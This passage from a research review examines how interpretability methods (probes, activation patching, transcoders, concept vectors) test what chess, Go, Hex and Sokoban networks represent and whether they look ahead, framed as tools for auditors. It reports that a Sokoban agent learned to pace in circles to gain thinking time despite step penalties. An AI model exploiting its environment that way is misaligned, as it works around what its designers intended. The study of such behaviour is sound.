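Tomlin and colleagues included 60 ordinary words as a control. Overall, the Go terms were clearly easier to predict than these words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. But the ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.89, higher than the Go term "ko". Presumably the network has no concept of "opponents", and reviewers just tend to write the word in positions where some real Go concept is present. A Go term with the same score would have looked like evidence that the network had learned the concept.

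More recent work on Go has mostly moved away from probes. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) maps the points a Go network weights most heavily in positions from two games. One map highlights the white stones that survive to the end of the game, and another highlights the stones involved in a ladder. These examples are useful for forming hypotheses, but two games are too few to test them. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) breaks the output of KataGo's value network into contributions from groups of stones. Relatively few groups matter, but most of these contain many stones, which makes them hard to name.

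### Hex: a stricter control, and a test of play

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) took an AlphaZero-style program that plays 9×9 Hex and probed it for nine concepts that players teach to beginners. The simplest is the bridge, two stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player can take the other to connect the stones.

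The team generated 2,500 boards for each concept. For boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's stones at random but kept the number of stones the same, so that a probe could not succeed by counting. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same way. The shuffled boards contain the same information but no longer mean anything in Hex. They subtracted the probe's accuracy on the shuffled boards from its accuracy on the real ones.

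Probes detected the two ladder concepts easily, but they did so on shuffled boards too, perhaps because ladders occur along the edge and can take fewer forms. Without the subtraction, the network would have seemed to have learned these concepts especially well.

Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the program could use each concept. For each one, they built 100 boards on which the program wins if it answers the opponent's moves as the concept requires, and loses otherwise. By the end of training, it could use all the concepts for connecting stones. It did worse with dead cells, which are empty cells that can't affect the result whoever fills them. The probes detected these less accurately, and the program still wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the tests. Training may not have rewarded learning them, since a wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already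 won.

During training, play improved before probe accuracy did. The search found the right moves first, and the network came to encode the concepts later, as it learned to predict the search. This order fits AlphaZero's training loop well, but it also means that good play on a test board doesn't show that the network encodes the concept. Lovering and colleagues say they haven't shown a causal link between encoding a concept and playing well. That would have required showing that the program misplays a bridge when its network fails to recognise one.

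### Why decodable does not mean used

A probe can succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. McGrath and colleagues' preprint contains a clear example, though they present it for a different purpose. One activation in the first layer responds to a certain pattern of pieces on d3, e3 and f3. Each activation in that layer is computed from only one square and its neighbours, so this one receives no input from the corners of the board. Yet it correlates with rooks on a1 and a8, because the pattern occurs mostly in the opening, before the rooks have moved. A probe for "rooks on their starting squares" could therefore use this activation to improve its predictions.

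Testing on new positions doesn't help with this problem, because the rooks are on their starting squares in those openings too. The random-network baseline doesn't help much either. Training may have created the detector for the central pattern, in which case the probe's score for the rooks would rise with training even if the network had learned nothing about rooks.

Even when the information is about the concept, the network may not use it. Stockfish has an imbalance term, which adjusts for combinations of pieces such as the bishop pair. Probes can read this term from the early blocks of AlphaZero's network but not from the last one, and when McGrath and colleagues predicted the value network's output, the term's weight was almost zero. So an auditor who probed block 5 and reported that AlphaZero "takes imbalance into account" would probably be wrong about how it evaluates positions, unless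 the network uses imbalance to compute something else.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can read from a language model's activations and what the model uses. They took a probe for whether a statement is true and split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into many small components. Switching off components that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's answer in up to 27 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for components that mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random components. They could not distinguish the first two kinds using the probe's weights alone.

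### Changing the activations

The way to find out whether a network uses some information is to change it and watch the output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a version in which researchers delete the direction that the probe reads and measure how much worse the model becomes. Another version adds to the activations h a step of size α along the probe's weights:

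h′ = h + α · w / ‖w‖

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses this on Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from a list of the earlier moves. The network never receives a picture of the board, but probes can read the board from its activations. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the same probes fail on an untrained copy. When researchers change the colour of a disc in the activations but not the list of moves, the network predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is much better evidence than a probe's score that the network uses the board information, since changing information it doesn't use would not affect its predictions in this way.

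The ladder in Go is an equally good example. Each of the attacker's moves threatens a capture, and the defender escapes by one step each time, so the chase runs diagonally across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses all the chased stones. But if another of the defender's stones is in the path, the chase fails. To judge the attacker's move, a player has to look for this "ladder breaker", which may be far away.

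KataGo gets the outcome of ladders as part of its input, so a probe for ladders there would mostly find what the programmers put in. Leela Zero (an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, distinct from Leela Chess Zero) gets only the stones and has to compute the outcome itself. On 50 pairs of positions that differed only in the breaker, its policy network gave the ladder move an average probability of 39.7 percent without the breaker and 3.4 percent with it.

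Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, can locate where this judgement arises. The test runs the network on the board without a breaker, but replaces some of its activations with those from the board that has one. It then measures how far the log-probability of the ladder move shifts towards its value with a real breaker. Leela Zero has 40 layers with 256 channels each, where a channel is a grid of one number per point on the board. Patching channel 118 alone, in just the first five layers, produces 79.9 percent of the full shift. This lowers the probability of the ladder move from about 40 percent to about 6 percent, although there is still no breaker on the board. The next most influential channel produces 15.7 percent of the shift.

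Channel 118 seems to respond to a stone in the path a ladder would take, whether or not anything is being chased along it, so it would be a mistake to call it the ladder detector. If one of the attacker's stones is moved so that there is no ladder, the network's choice of move changes completely but the channel stays almost the same. The result also covers ladders in only one diagonal direction. The network handles the other three separately, apparently with similar channels. Patching showed very clearly that the channel matters, but finding out what it represents required testing more positions.

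Correlated concepts also complicate interventions. Suppose a queen is shielding its king from attack, and an auditor wants to see what the network does when the opponent can't capture the queen. Moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, which changes much more than one concept. Editing the activations avoids this, but it may put the network into a state that no real position produces, and then its output may be meaningless. The auditor can use a random edit of the same size as a control. If it disturbs the output just as much, the effect of the original edit can't be attributed to the concept.

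### What an auditor can say after a probe succeeds

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot control, distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. The claims would be as follows for king safety in AlphaZero.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Weak decodability: the activations carry a signal that goes along with king safety | The probe predicts the score in new positions of the usual kind |
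| Strong decodability: the signal follows king safety itself | The same probe stays accurate when someone edits the position, for example by removing the pawns in front of the king |
| Steerability: the network uses the signal | Shifting the activations along the probe's direction changes the evaluation or the move as a less safe king would |

A probe that beats its baselines supports the first claim, and nearly all the results for AlphaZero are of this kind. For king safety, they hold for a particular block and formula, in positions from human games, which differ from the positions AlphaZero reaches in self-play. An auditor may conclude that training made Stockfish's king safety score easier to read from the network, but not that AlphaZero understands king safety or that it played a particular move to protect its king.

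*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) describes a method that explains in words why an engine prefers one move to another. It then tests whether the ideas in the explanation also separate good positions from bad ones in continuations the method hasn't used. An explanation that passes is useful to a chess player, but the test does not show whether the engine arrived at the move that way, as the paper says.

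Probes also detect only the concepts that researchers choose to test. McGrath and colleagues' scores mostly level off halfway through the network, and what the later blocks compute is largely outside their 209 concepts. Methods that search for concepts without labels are meant to find what probes miss.

In the earlier example, the policy network gave a winning sacrifice a probability of 0.02. Suppose a probe for "a sacrifice is available here" passes every baseline and keeps working when the auditor edits the position. Then the network very probably represents the sacrifice, but the probe doesn't show why the probability is low. The network may have detected a supposed flaw in this particular sacrifice, or it may rate such sacrifices low in general. To tell which, the auditor has to change the feature of the position that would make the sacrifice fail and see whether the probability changes.

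## Finding concepts that people have not named

Labelled probes, such as those of McGrath and colleagues, miss any concept that nobody thought to test for. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a chess network with 270 million parameters. They detected these concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones. One possible reason is that the deeper layers compute things that chess players have no word for.

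An auditor looking for concepts that people have not named has to start from the network instead of a list of concepts. One method is to search for whatever separates AlphaZero's chosen lines of play from its rejected ones. Another is to split a network's computation into many small parts and interpret them afterwards.

### From a preferred line to a concept vector

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and assumes that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. It first appeared as a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

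One method starts with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, choose different moves. The stronger version has presumably learned something about these positions that the weaker one has not. The search tree for each position contains the line of play that AlphaZero selects and many lines that it explored and rated lower. If the selected line follows a plan, its positions should share something that the positions along a worse line lack.

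Let z⁺ₜ be the activations of one layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a worse one. The method looks for the vector v with the smallest

Σ |vᵢ|, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where T is the length of the line. The concept must therefore be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality runs the other way. As in the sparse probes, most entries of v end up at zero. (A vector of nothing but zeros would satisfy the inequalities as they stand, so in practice the two sides have to differ by some margin.) The researchers discard pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary.

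They also add worse lines that branch off one or more moves later, each with its own inequalities. These extra inequalities rule out some vectors that fit by accident, but in a layer with 16,384 activations, many such vectors are still possible. Many of the resulting vectors apply only to the position they came from or represent a concept that players already know.

Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search by counting how many independent directions the activations span in AlphaZero's games and in grandmasters' games. In layer 19, at the end of the network's main body, the counts were 8,269 for AlphaZero and 7,857 for the grandmasters. In the policy layer they were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw boards showed no such difference, with counts of 728 and 730. The researchers therefore looked for new concepts in layer 19 and the policy layer.

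### Can it be taught, and is it new?

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. Schut and colleagues collected positions, called prototypes, that satisfy a vector's inequalities. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in less than 20 percent of these positions. They trained this student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. For the concepts that passed, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training would have.

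As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they improved less on the concept's test positions. But the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random test positions. The prototypes seem to be better training positions in general, so part of the gain may be unrelated to any particular concept.

The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers compute one set of basic directions from the activations in AlphaZero's games and another from those in human games. They keep a vector only if AlphaZero's directions reproduce it more accurately than the human ones, no matter how many directions they use. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. Out of every 1,000 vectors, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

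Novelty in this sense is fairly narrow. An idea can be rare in human games without being new, because grandmasters may know it well but avoid it as too risky against a human opponent.

### The trial with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players received only puzzles, with no names or descriptions of the concepts. In phase 1, each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

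| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives +6 for the fourth player, which would be right for 7 of 16. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, and one player gave 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

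Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But with eight rises, three ties and two falls averaging 0.85, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain is probably still more than chance, but the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. The student networks had one, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the players may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that top players look for non-obvious ideas anyway, and they describe the trial as a proof of concept. The missing control matters more because of what happened in Go. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that human players improved by learning from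 AlphaGo's unconventional play, without any concept vectors.

One of the puzzles shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose.

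In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and five moves later pushes a pawn away from its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims. That description would fit much strong chess, and they concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common.

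### Splitting the network into features

The other method, sparse decomposition, does not depend on search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* applies it to the policy network of Leela, a transformer with 15 layers and 1,024 activations per square. In each layer, an attention module moves information between squares, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each square separately. An MLP's individual units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things.

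A transcoder is a wider substitute for one MLP. It learns to produce the same output from the same input, but it may use only a few of its units at a time:

z = TopK(W_E · x + b_E),  ŷ = W_D · z + b_D

Here x is the MLP's input for one square, and ŷ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_D is the direction in which that feature changes the output. Leela's transcoders have 16,384 features per layer, of which 30 are active on each square. Having so few active at once is meant to make each feature stand for something recognisable.

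Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, does the same for the attention modules. An ordinary attention head carries many numbers from square to square. A Lorsa feature reads a single number from each square, weights it by the attention that square receives, and writes the sum along one direction. An auditor can therefore see which squares contributed, for example that a bishop on d3 activated a feature on h7.

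Training used about 12.5 million positions from Lichess and no concept labels. Afterwards the researchers looked at the boards that activated a feature most, guessed what the feature detected, and wrote a rule to test the guess. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active.

| What the rule describes | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
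|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100 | 100 |
| A piece that one's own pawn can capture | 97.0 | 86.6 |
| Squares an opponent's rook covers along its rank | 99.3 | 23.8 |
| A square where one's own queen or rook can give check | 64.5 | 75.2 |
| A threat of mate in one by the opponent's queen | 67.0 | 10.0 |

The feature for mate threats stays inactive for nine out of ten of the threats that match its rule. The researchers suspect that the network divides such threats among several more specific features. If so, an auditor can't conclude from one inactive feature that the network has missed a threat. The labels also need care, because the researchers interpret the feature in the fourth row as a "checkmate target" but tested a rule that covers any check. Of about 490,000 features, they published rules for 21 that they considered interpretable.

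Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored how consistent the activations looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and single neurons 2.05. The average complexity ratings were only 2.25, 2.54 and 1.45, in the same order. A player has to recognise a pattern to call it consistent, so a feature that represents a concept nobody has named would probably score badly.

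Research on language models gives another reason for caution. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that around half of the active features in late layers were close copies of single neurons. Neurons were about as consistent as transcoder features on their strongest activations, and less consistent only when the samples came from the whole range of activations. So the gap between 4.15 and 2.05 may depend partly on which activations the players saw.

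The features that don't copy a neuron may be less dependable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. Transcoders did find some features that neurons lack, such as those for particular two-word phrases.

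*Sparse Transformer* (2026) is more favourable to transcoders. In a test network whose true features are known, they beat sparse autoencoders, an older kind of decomposition, on every measure. The comparison does not include plain neurons, so it doesn't address Shabalin and Piotrowski's point. Training Leela's transcoders a second time would show which of their features are stable.

### A mate in one that Leela rated at 28.8 percent

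To explain a move, which a list of features can't do, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* builds what it calls a reasoning pathway. As in the tests of probe directions, the researchers shift the activations along a direction, here by α · a · w, where a is how active a feature is and w is its output direction. Setting α = −1 removes the feature's contribution. They remove each active feature in turn, measure how the probability of the move changes, and keep the 200 features with the largest effect. Then they remove each of these again and connect it to any later feature whose activation changes by more than a tenth. Finally, they group features with similar meanings by hand.

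They applied this to a position in which White can mate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen from h3, since the bishop on d3 protects the queen there. Leela's policy solves 99.6 percent of ordinary mate-in-one puzzles, but here it gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8 percent. Its top move, at 35.8 percent, was a pawn capture of a knight on g7, and it gave a queen capture on d7 26.1 percent.

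The pathway contained three Lorsa features that carry information about the bishop's control of h7 from d3 to h7. When the researchers cut this connection, the probability of mate fell from 28.8 to 23.4 percent. When they subtracted the features twice (α = −2), it fell to 0.7 percent. They justify the double subtraction by pointing out that several layers contain similar features. But it gives the network a negative amount of each feature, which perhaps no real position does.

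A cleaner test used the feature for squares that an opponent's rook covers. Black's rook on f7 does not defend h7, because the knight on g7 blocks it, and the feature was active only on g7. When the researchers copied the feature's activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of mate fell to 9.3 percent. This is good evidence that the network uses the feature to judge whether the capture works.

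The explanation of the error itself is less convincing. White also has a pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. The probability of mate rose to 91.7 percent when the researchers removed the pawn, and to 90.6 percent when they left it there but switched off the feature that detects it. They conclude that the network overrates its defences and is less likely to move the queen because the pawn protects her.

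The researchers tested two steps of this account. Weakening a feature for queen exchanges, which depends on the pawn, raised the probability of mate by 3.6 percent. Making g7 look exposed to a rook attack lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.8 to 32.6 percent. Both effects were in the predicted direction, but they were tiny compared with the 62-point jump the researchers set out to explain. Switching off a detector for the g2 pawn is also much the same as removing the pawn, which an auditor can do without a transcoder. Most of what happens between the pawn and the decision remains unknown. Other experiments on Leela address whether such errors are isolated or follow a pattern.

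Pathways for different moves are largely separate. The 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves overlapped by 7 percent on average, and by 1.6 percent when the network was confident. Explaining the chosen move therefore does little to show why another move scored badly, and an auditor would have to build a pathway for that move too. The researchers mostly work with moves to which the network assigns a probability above 25 percent, because the effects on less likely moves are noisy. Their method would work worst on moves like a winning sacrifice to which the network assigns only 2 percent.

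### How much of the computation the features cover

Each of Leela's transcoders and Lorsa modules explains more than 60 percent of the variance in the output of the module it replaces. That can leave up to 40 percent unexplained in a single module, and Leela has 30 modules between the board position and the chosen move.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders whose features can contribute to all later layers of the 8-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-8B. Their best version left 27 percent of the variance unexplained. To trace a prediction, they added an "error node" for whatever the transcoder missed in each layer, then measured how much influence passed through features and how much through errors. At a typical step, 90 percent of the incoming influence came from features, but only 62 percent passed through features alone over the whole route from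 input to output.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this kind of tracing takes the attention patterns as given, so even the 62 percent leaves them unexplained. Lorsa partly covers attention in Leela. The same review describes a related method in which removing the error nodes severely disrupts the model, so they can't be dismissed as noise. Limited computing power is another obstacle, and was part of the reason Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder for only two layers of another chess network, Maia-3.

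The share of a network's computation that people can explain is smaller than these coverage figures, and for Leela it is probably much smaller. A feature counts towards the 62 percent even if nobody knows what it detects. Variance also doesn't measure importance. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a model's most active neurons, added a small correction and got closer to the model's original predictions than transcoders did, although far more of the variance remained unexplained.

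### Whether a concept that experts can use has been audited

If the grandmasters' gains are real, they are useful to an auditor, because a person who can predict a network's moves in new positions has learned something about how it plays, even if they can't put it into words. But after the lesson the four grandmasters still agreed with AlphaZero in fewer than half of the puzzles, and what they learned is hard to teach to another auditor or write into a report.

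More seriously, the procedure doesn't check whether AlphaZero is right. Suppose its network misjudges some type of position, and its search therefore prefers a bad plan. The vector would pass the first filter because a student network can learn to copy the plan, and the second because humans don't make the same mistake. The grandmasters would then score points for repeating the error. In chess, someone could catch this by giving the positions to a different strong engine, but most fields have no such independent check. The LessWrong post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* connects this work with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, but an overseer who wants that also needs to know when the system is wrong.

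It is also unclear whether AlphaZero uses the concepts. The filters and the trial show that a vector picks out useful puzzles, but they never change the network's activations. An auditor could test this on the bishop puzzle by moving Black's pawn from h6 back to h7 and checking whether the concept's strength falls and the network stops choosing the queen sacrifice. The auditor could then return to the original position, reduce the activations along the concept vector, and check whether the network again stops choosing the sacrifice. Outsiders can't do this with AlphaZero, because DeepMind has not released its code or games. They could do it with Leela, whose networks are public, but the Leela features with published rules all describe things that chess players can already name.

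## Evidence of look-ahead inside the network

Even without a search program, Leela's policy network might look ahead within its 15 layers before producing its output. If it prefers a sacrifice because it has calculated the checkmate that follows, the explanation is a line of play that an auditor can check on a board. But if it prefers the sacrifice because similar ones won in training, the auditor has no line to check, and the move will be wrong wherever the similarity is misleading.

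Discussions of internal search often merge three claims. The weakest is that the network's activations represent future moves, which a probe can support. A stronger claim is that these representations affect the output, which takes an intervention to show. The strongest is that the network runs a general search procedure. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A network could represent and use future moves without searching in this sense. For instance, it could have memorised many common combinations and represent the next move of whichever one it recognises.

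### Choosing puzzles that simple rules do not solve

The main evidence in chess comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), a study of Leela's policy network with the external search switched off. The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so the "third move" of a line is the solver's second, played after the opponent's reply.

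Many chess positions need no look-ahead, so the researchers had to find some that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. To remove the easy ones, they discarded every puzzle in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10 percent. They also required Leela to give each of these moves at least 50 percent, because there is little point in looking for the winning line inside a network that doesn't find it. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so that the opponent had no obvious alternative. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent.

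This filter removes positions that a very small network can solve with rules of thumb, but not those that can be solved with more elaborate rules, which a network of Leela's size is large enough to learn. It also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move from 47 to 83 percent. Such a reply usually captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much stronger in these puzzles than in the rest, so the results are better evidence about sacrifices than about chess tactics in general.

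### One puzzle under activation patching

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White's rook then goes from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

Activation patching needs a second position that differs from the first in one relevant detail. The researchers generate a few hundred variants by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They keep those in which Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10 percent while the weak network's output hardly changes, then choose the one that changes that output least. In this puzzle the change is on h6, which is on the same file as h4, so a piece there would presumably block the rook's check, which matters only two moves later.

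Leela stores a separate set of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers run Leela on the original position but replace one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered position. They measure how much this lowers the log-odds of the best move, log(p / (1 − p)), and repeat the process for every square and layer.

In the early layers, only h6 has a large effect, because the inputs differ only on that square. In the last layers, the large effect is at g6, because Leela computes a move's score from the activations on its start and target squares. In the middle layers, the most important square is h4, which the rook will reach only after White sacrifices the knight and Black captures it.

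The same pattern appears across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowers the log-odds of the best move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, the researchers measured the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the target of the first move. Those effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37 percent. Oddly, the square of the opponent's reply has no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, but they aren't sure.

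### From the third move back to the first

If the network's choice of g6 depends on h4, its attention heads have to carry the information from one square to the other. Leela has 360 of them, each with 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that set how much information each square receives from every other square.

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time and found that head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, the head's largest weight carried information from the target of the third move to the target of the first, here from h4 to g6. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a move's probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect across the full set of puzzles, which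 consists mostly of sacrifices. In puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square, however, zeroing the single weight had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together.

A further experiment tested whether the network computes what a piece could do after moving. Some heads connect squares that a particular type of piece could move between, and the researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move to h4, the network might use the rook heads to compute which squares a rook on h4 would attack. In puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, the researchers therefore cut the flow of information out of that move's target square in the heads for the piece that moves, but kept the connection to the square it comes from. The log-odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. Cutting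 the heads for other pieces, or the flow out of a random square, had little effect. This is probably the best evidence in the study that Leela computes consequences of a move before it is played.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The last experiment asks whether the activations show where the third move will land. The probe resembles the calculation inside an attention head. Given the target square t of the first move, it assigns every square y the probability

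Pr(y) ∝ exp((U · h_y) · (V · h_t))

where h_y and h_t are the activations on the two squares, and U and V are trained matrices that each reduce 768 numbers to 32. A similar probe then predicts which square the piece comes from.

Jenner and colleagues trained the probe on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy for the target square peaked at 92 percent after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15 percent on a copy of Leela with random parameters. Random guessing among 64 squares would give less than 2 percent, so the probe learns something about chess puzzles even without a trained network, but far too little to account for the 92 percent.

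The probe's high accuracy applies to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line, and the probe needs the first move as input, which limits its use in an audit. When Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it may have looked ahead along some other line, but Jenner and colleagues note that this would be hard to show without knowing the line. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the patching, head and probe experiments on puzzles where Leela's final choice is wrong. They found that the network still represented the winning line, so intact look-ahead doesn't guarantee the right move.

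### How far ahead, and along how many lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer lines in the same network. Patching the target square of the fifth move has a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Patching the target square of the seventh move, which is the solver's fourth after three replies, has a small effect, but a probe for this move does only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

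The effects depend heavily on the type of puzzle. The effect for the fifth move is strong when the solver makes two sacrifices in a row and the opponent captures both, but it almost disappears when the fifth move captures a piece that has just moved. Head 12 in layer 12 is most active when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer has a similar function in lines without a mate. A single general procedure would not obviously need separate parts for these cases.

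However, head 12 also carries information from the square of the fifth move to the squares of the third and first moves, and sometimes a little from the square of the seventh. It responds to a similar arrangement of squares whether it occurs early or late in the line. If the network had simply stored each combination, we would have no particular reason to expect it to reuse one head in this way.

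Cruz also tested whether the network represents more than one line, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. The test needed puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent, and in which the continuation after each is clear. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other.

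So the network seems to represent both lines at once, at least in these puzzles. The evidence that it compares them is weaker. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that damages line B tends to raise the probability of line A, even if the network evaluates each line in isolation. Consistent with isolated evaluation, head 12 carried information backwards within each line but not between them. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

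### Sokoban agents that learned to plan

The evidence for a general procedure is much stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The agents in these studies use a network design by Guez and colleagues from 2019. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square of the level. The network runs its layers three times before each action and keeps their activations as a memory from one action to the next. Training rewards the agent for solving levels but gives it no search program or model of what its actions will do.

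Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction the next push would go. A second probe predicted from which side the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. Both did far better than probes that received the raw board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow was occasionally missing.

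The researchers also saw these routes change before the agent moved. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box along a short route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. In another, it reassigned boxes to different targets. To measure how much plans improved with more time, they made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour better as the rounds went on.

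To test whether the agent follows the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its direction for moving along the long route at the start of that route. They left the rest of the long route for the agent to work out. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with edits of similar size from untrained probes as a control.

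| Edited layer | Agent's route: trained probe (%) | Agent's route: control (%) | Box's route: trained probe (%) | Box's route: control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The control results vary widely between random probes, so the exact gaps mean little, but the edits clearly work. In the paper's examples, the decoded plan also switches to the long route, which suggests that the edit changed the plan and the agent then followed it.

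Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found similar plans in standard levels that are too hard to solve greedily. Their probe predicted more than 90 percent of box movements 50 steps in advance. Editing the activations redirected a box in 82.5 percent of cases when any of the three other directions counted as a success, but in only 49.3 percent on average when one specific direction was required. The agent often would not push a box into a position where it would get stuck.

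The agent also sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments. When the researchers gave the agent six free steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to circle to get more time to compute.

Even so, the 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search. The researchers found no representation of how good each plan was. The levels that needed more thinking time also did not correspond to those where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions.

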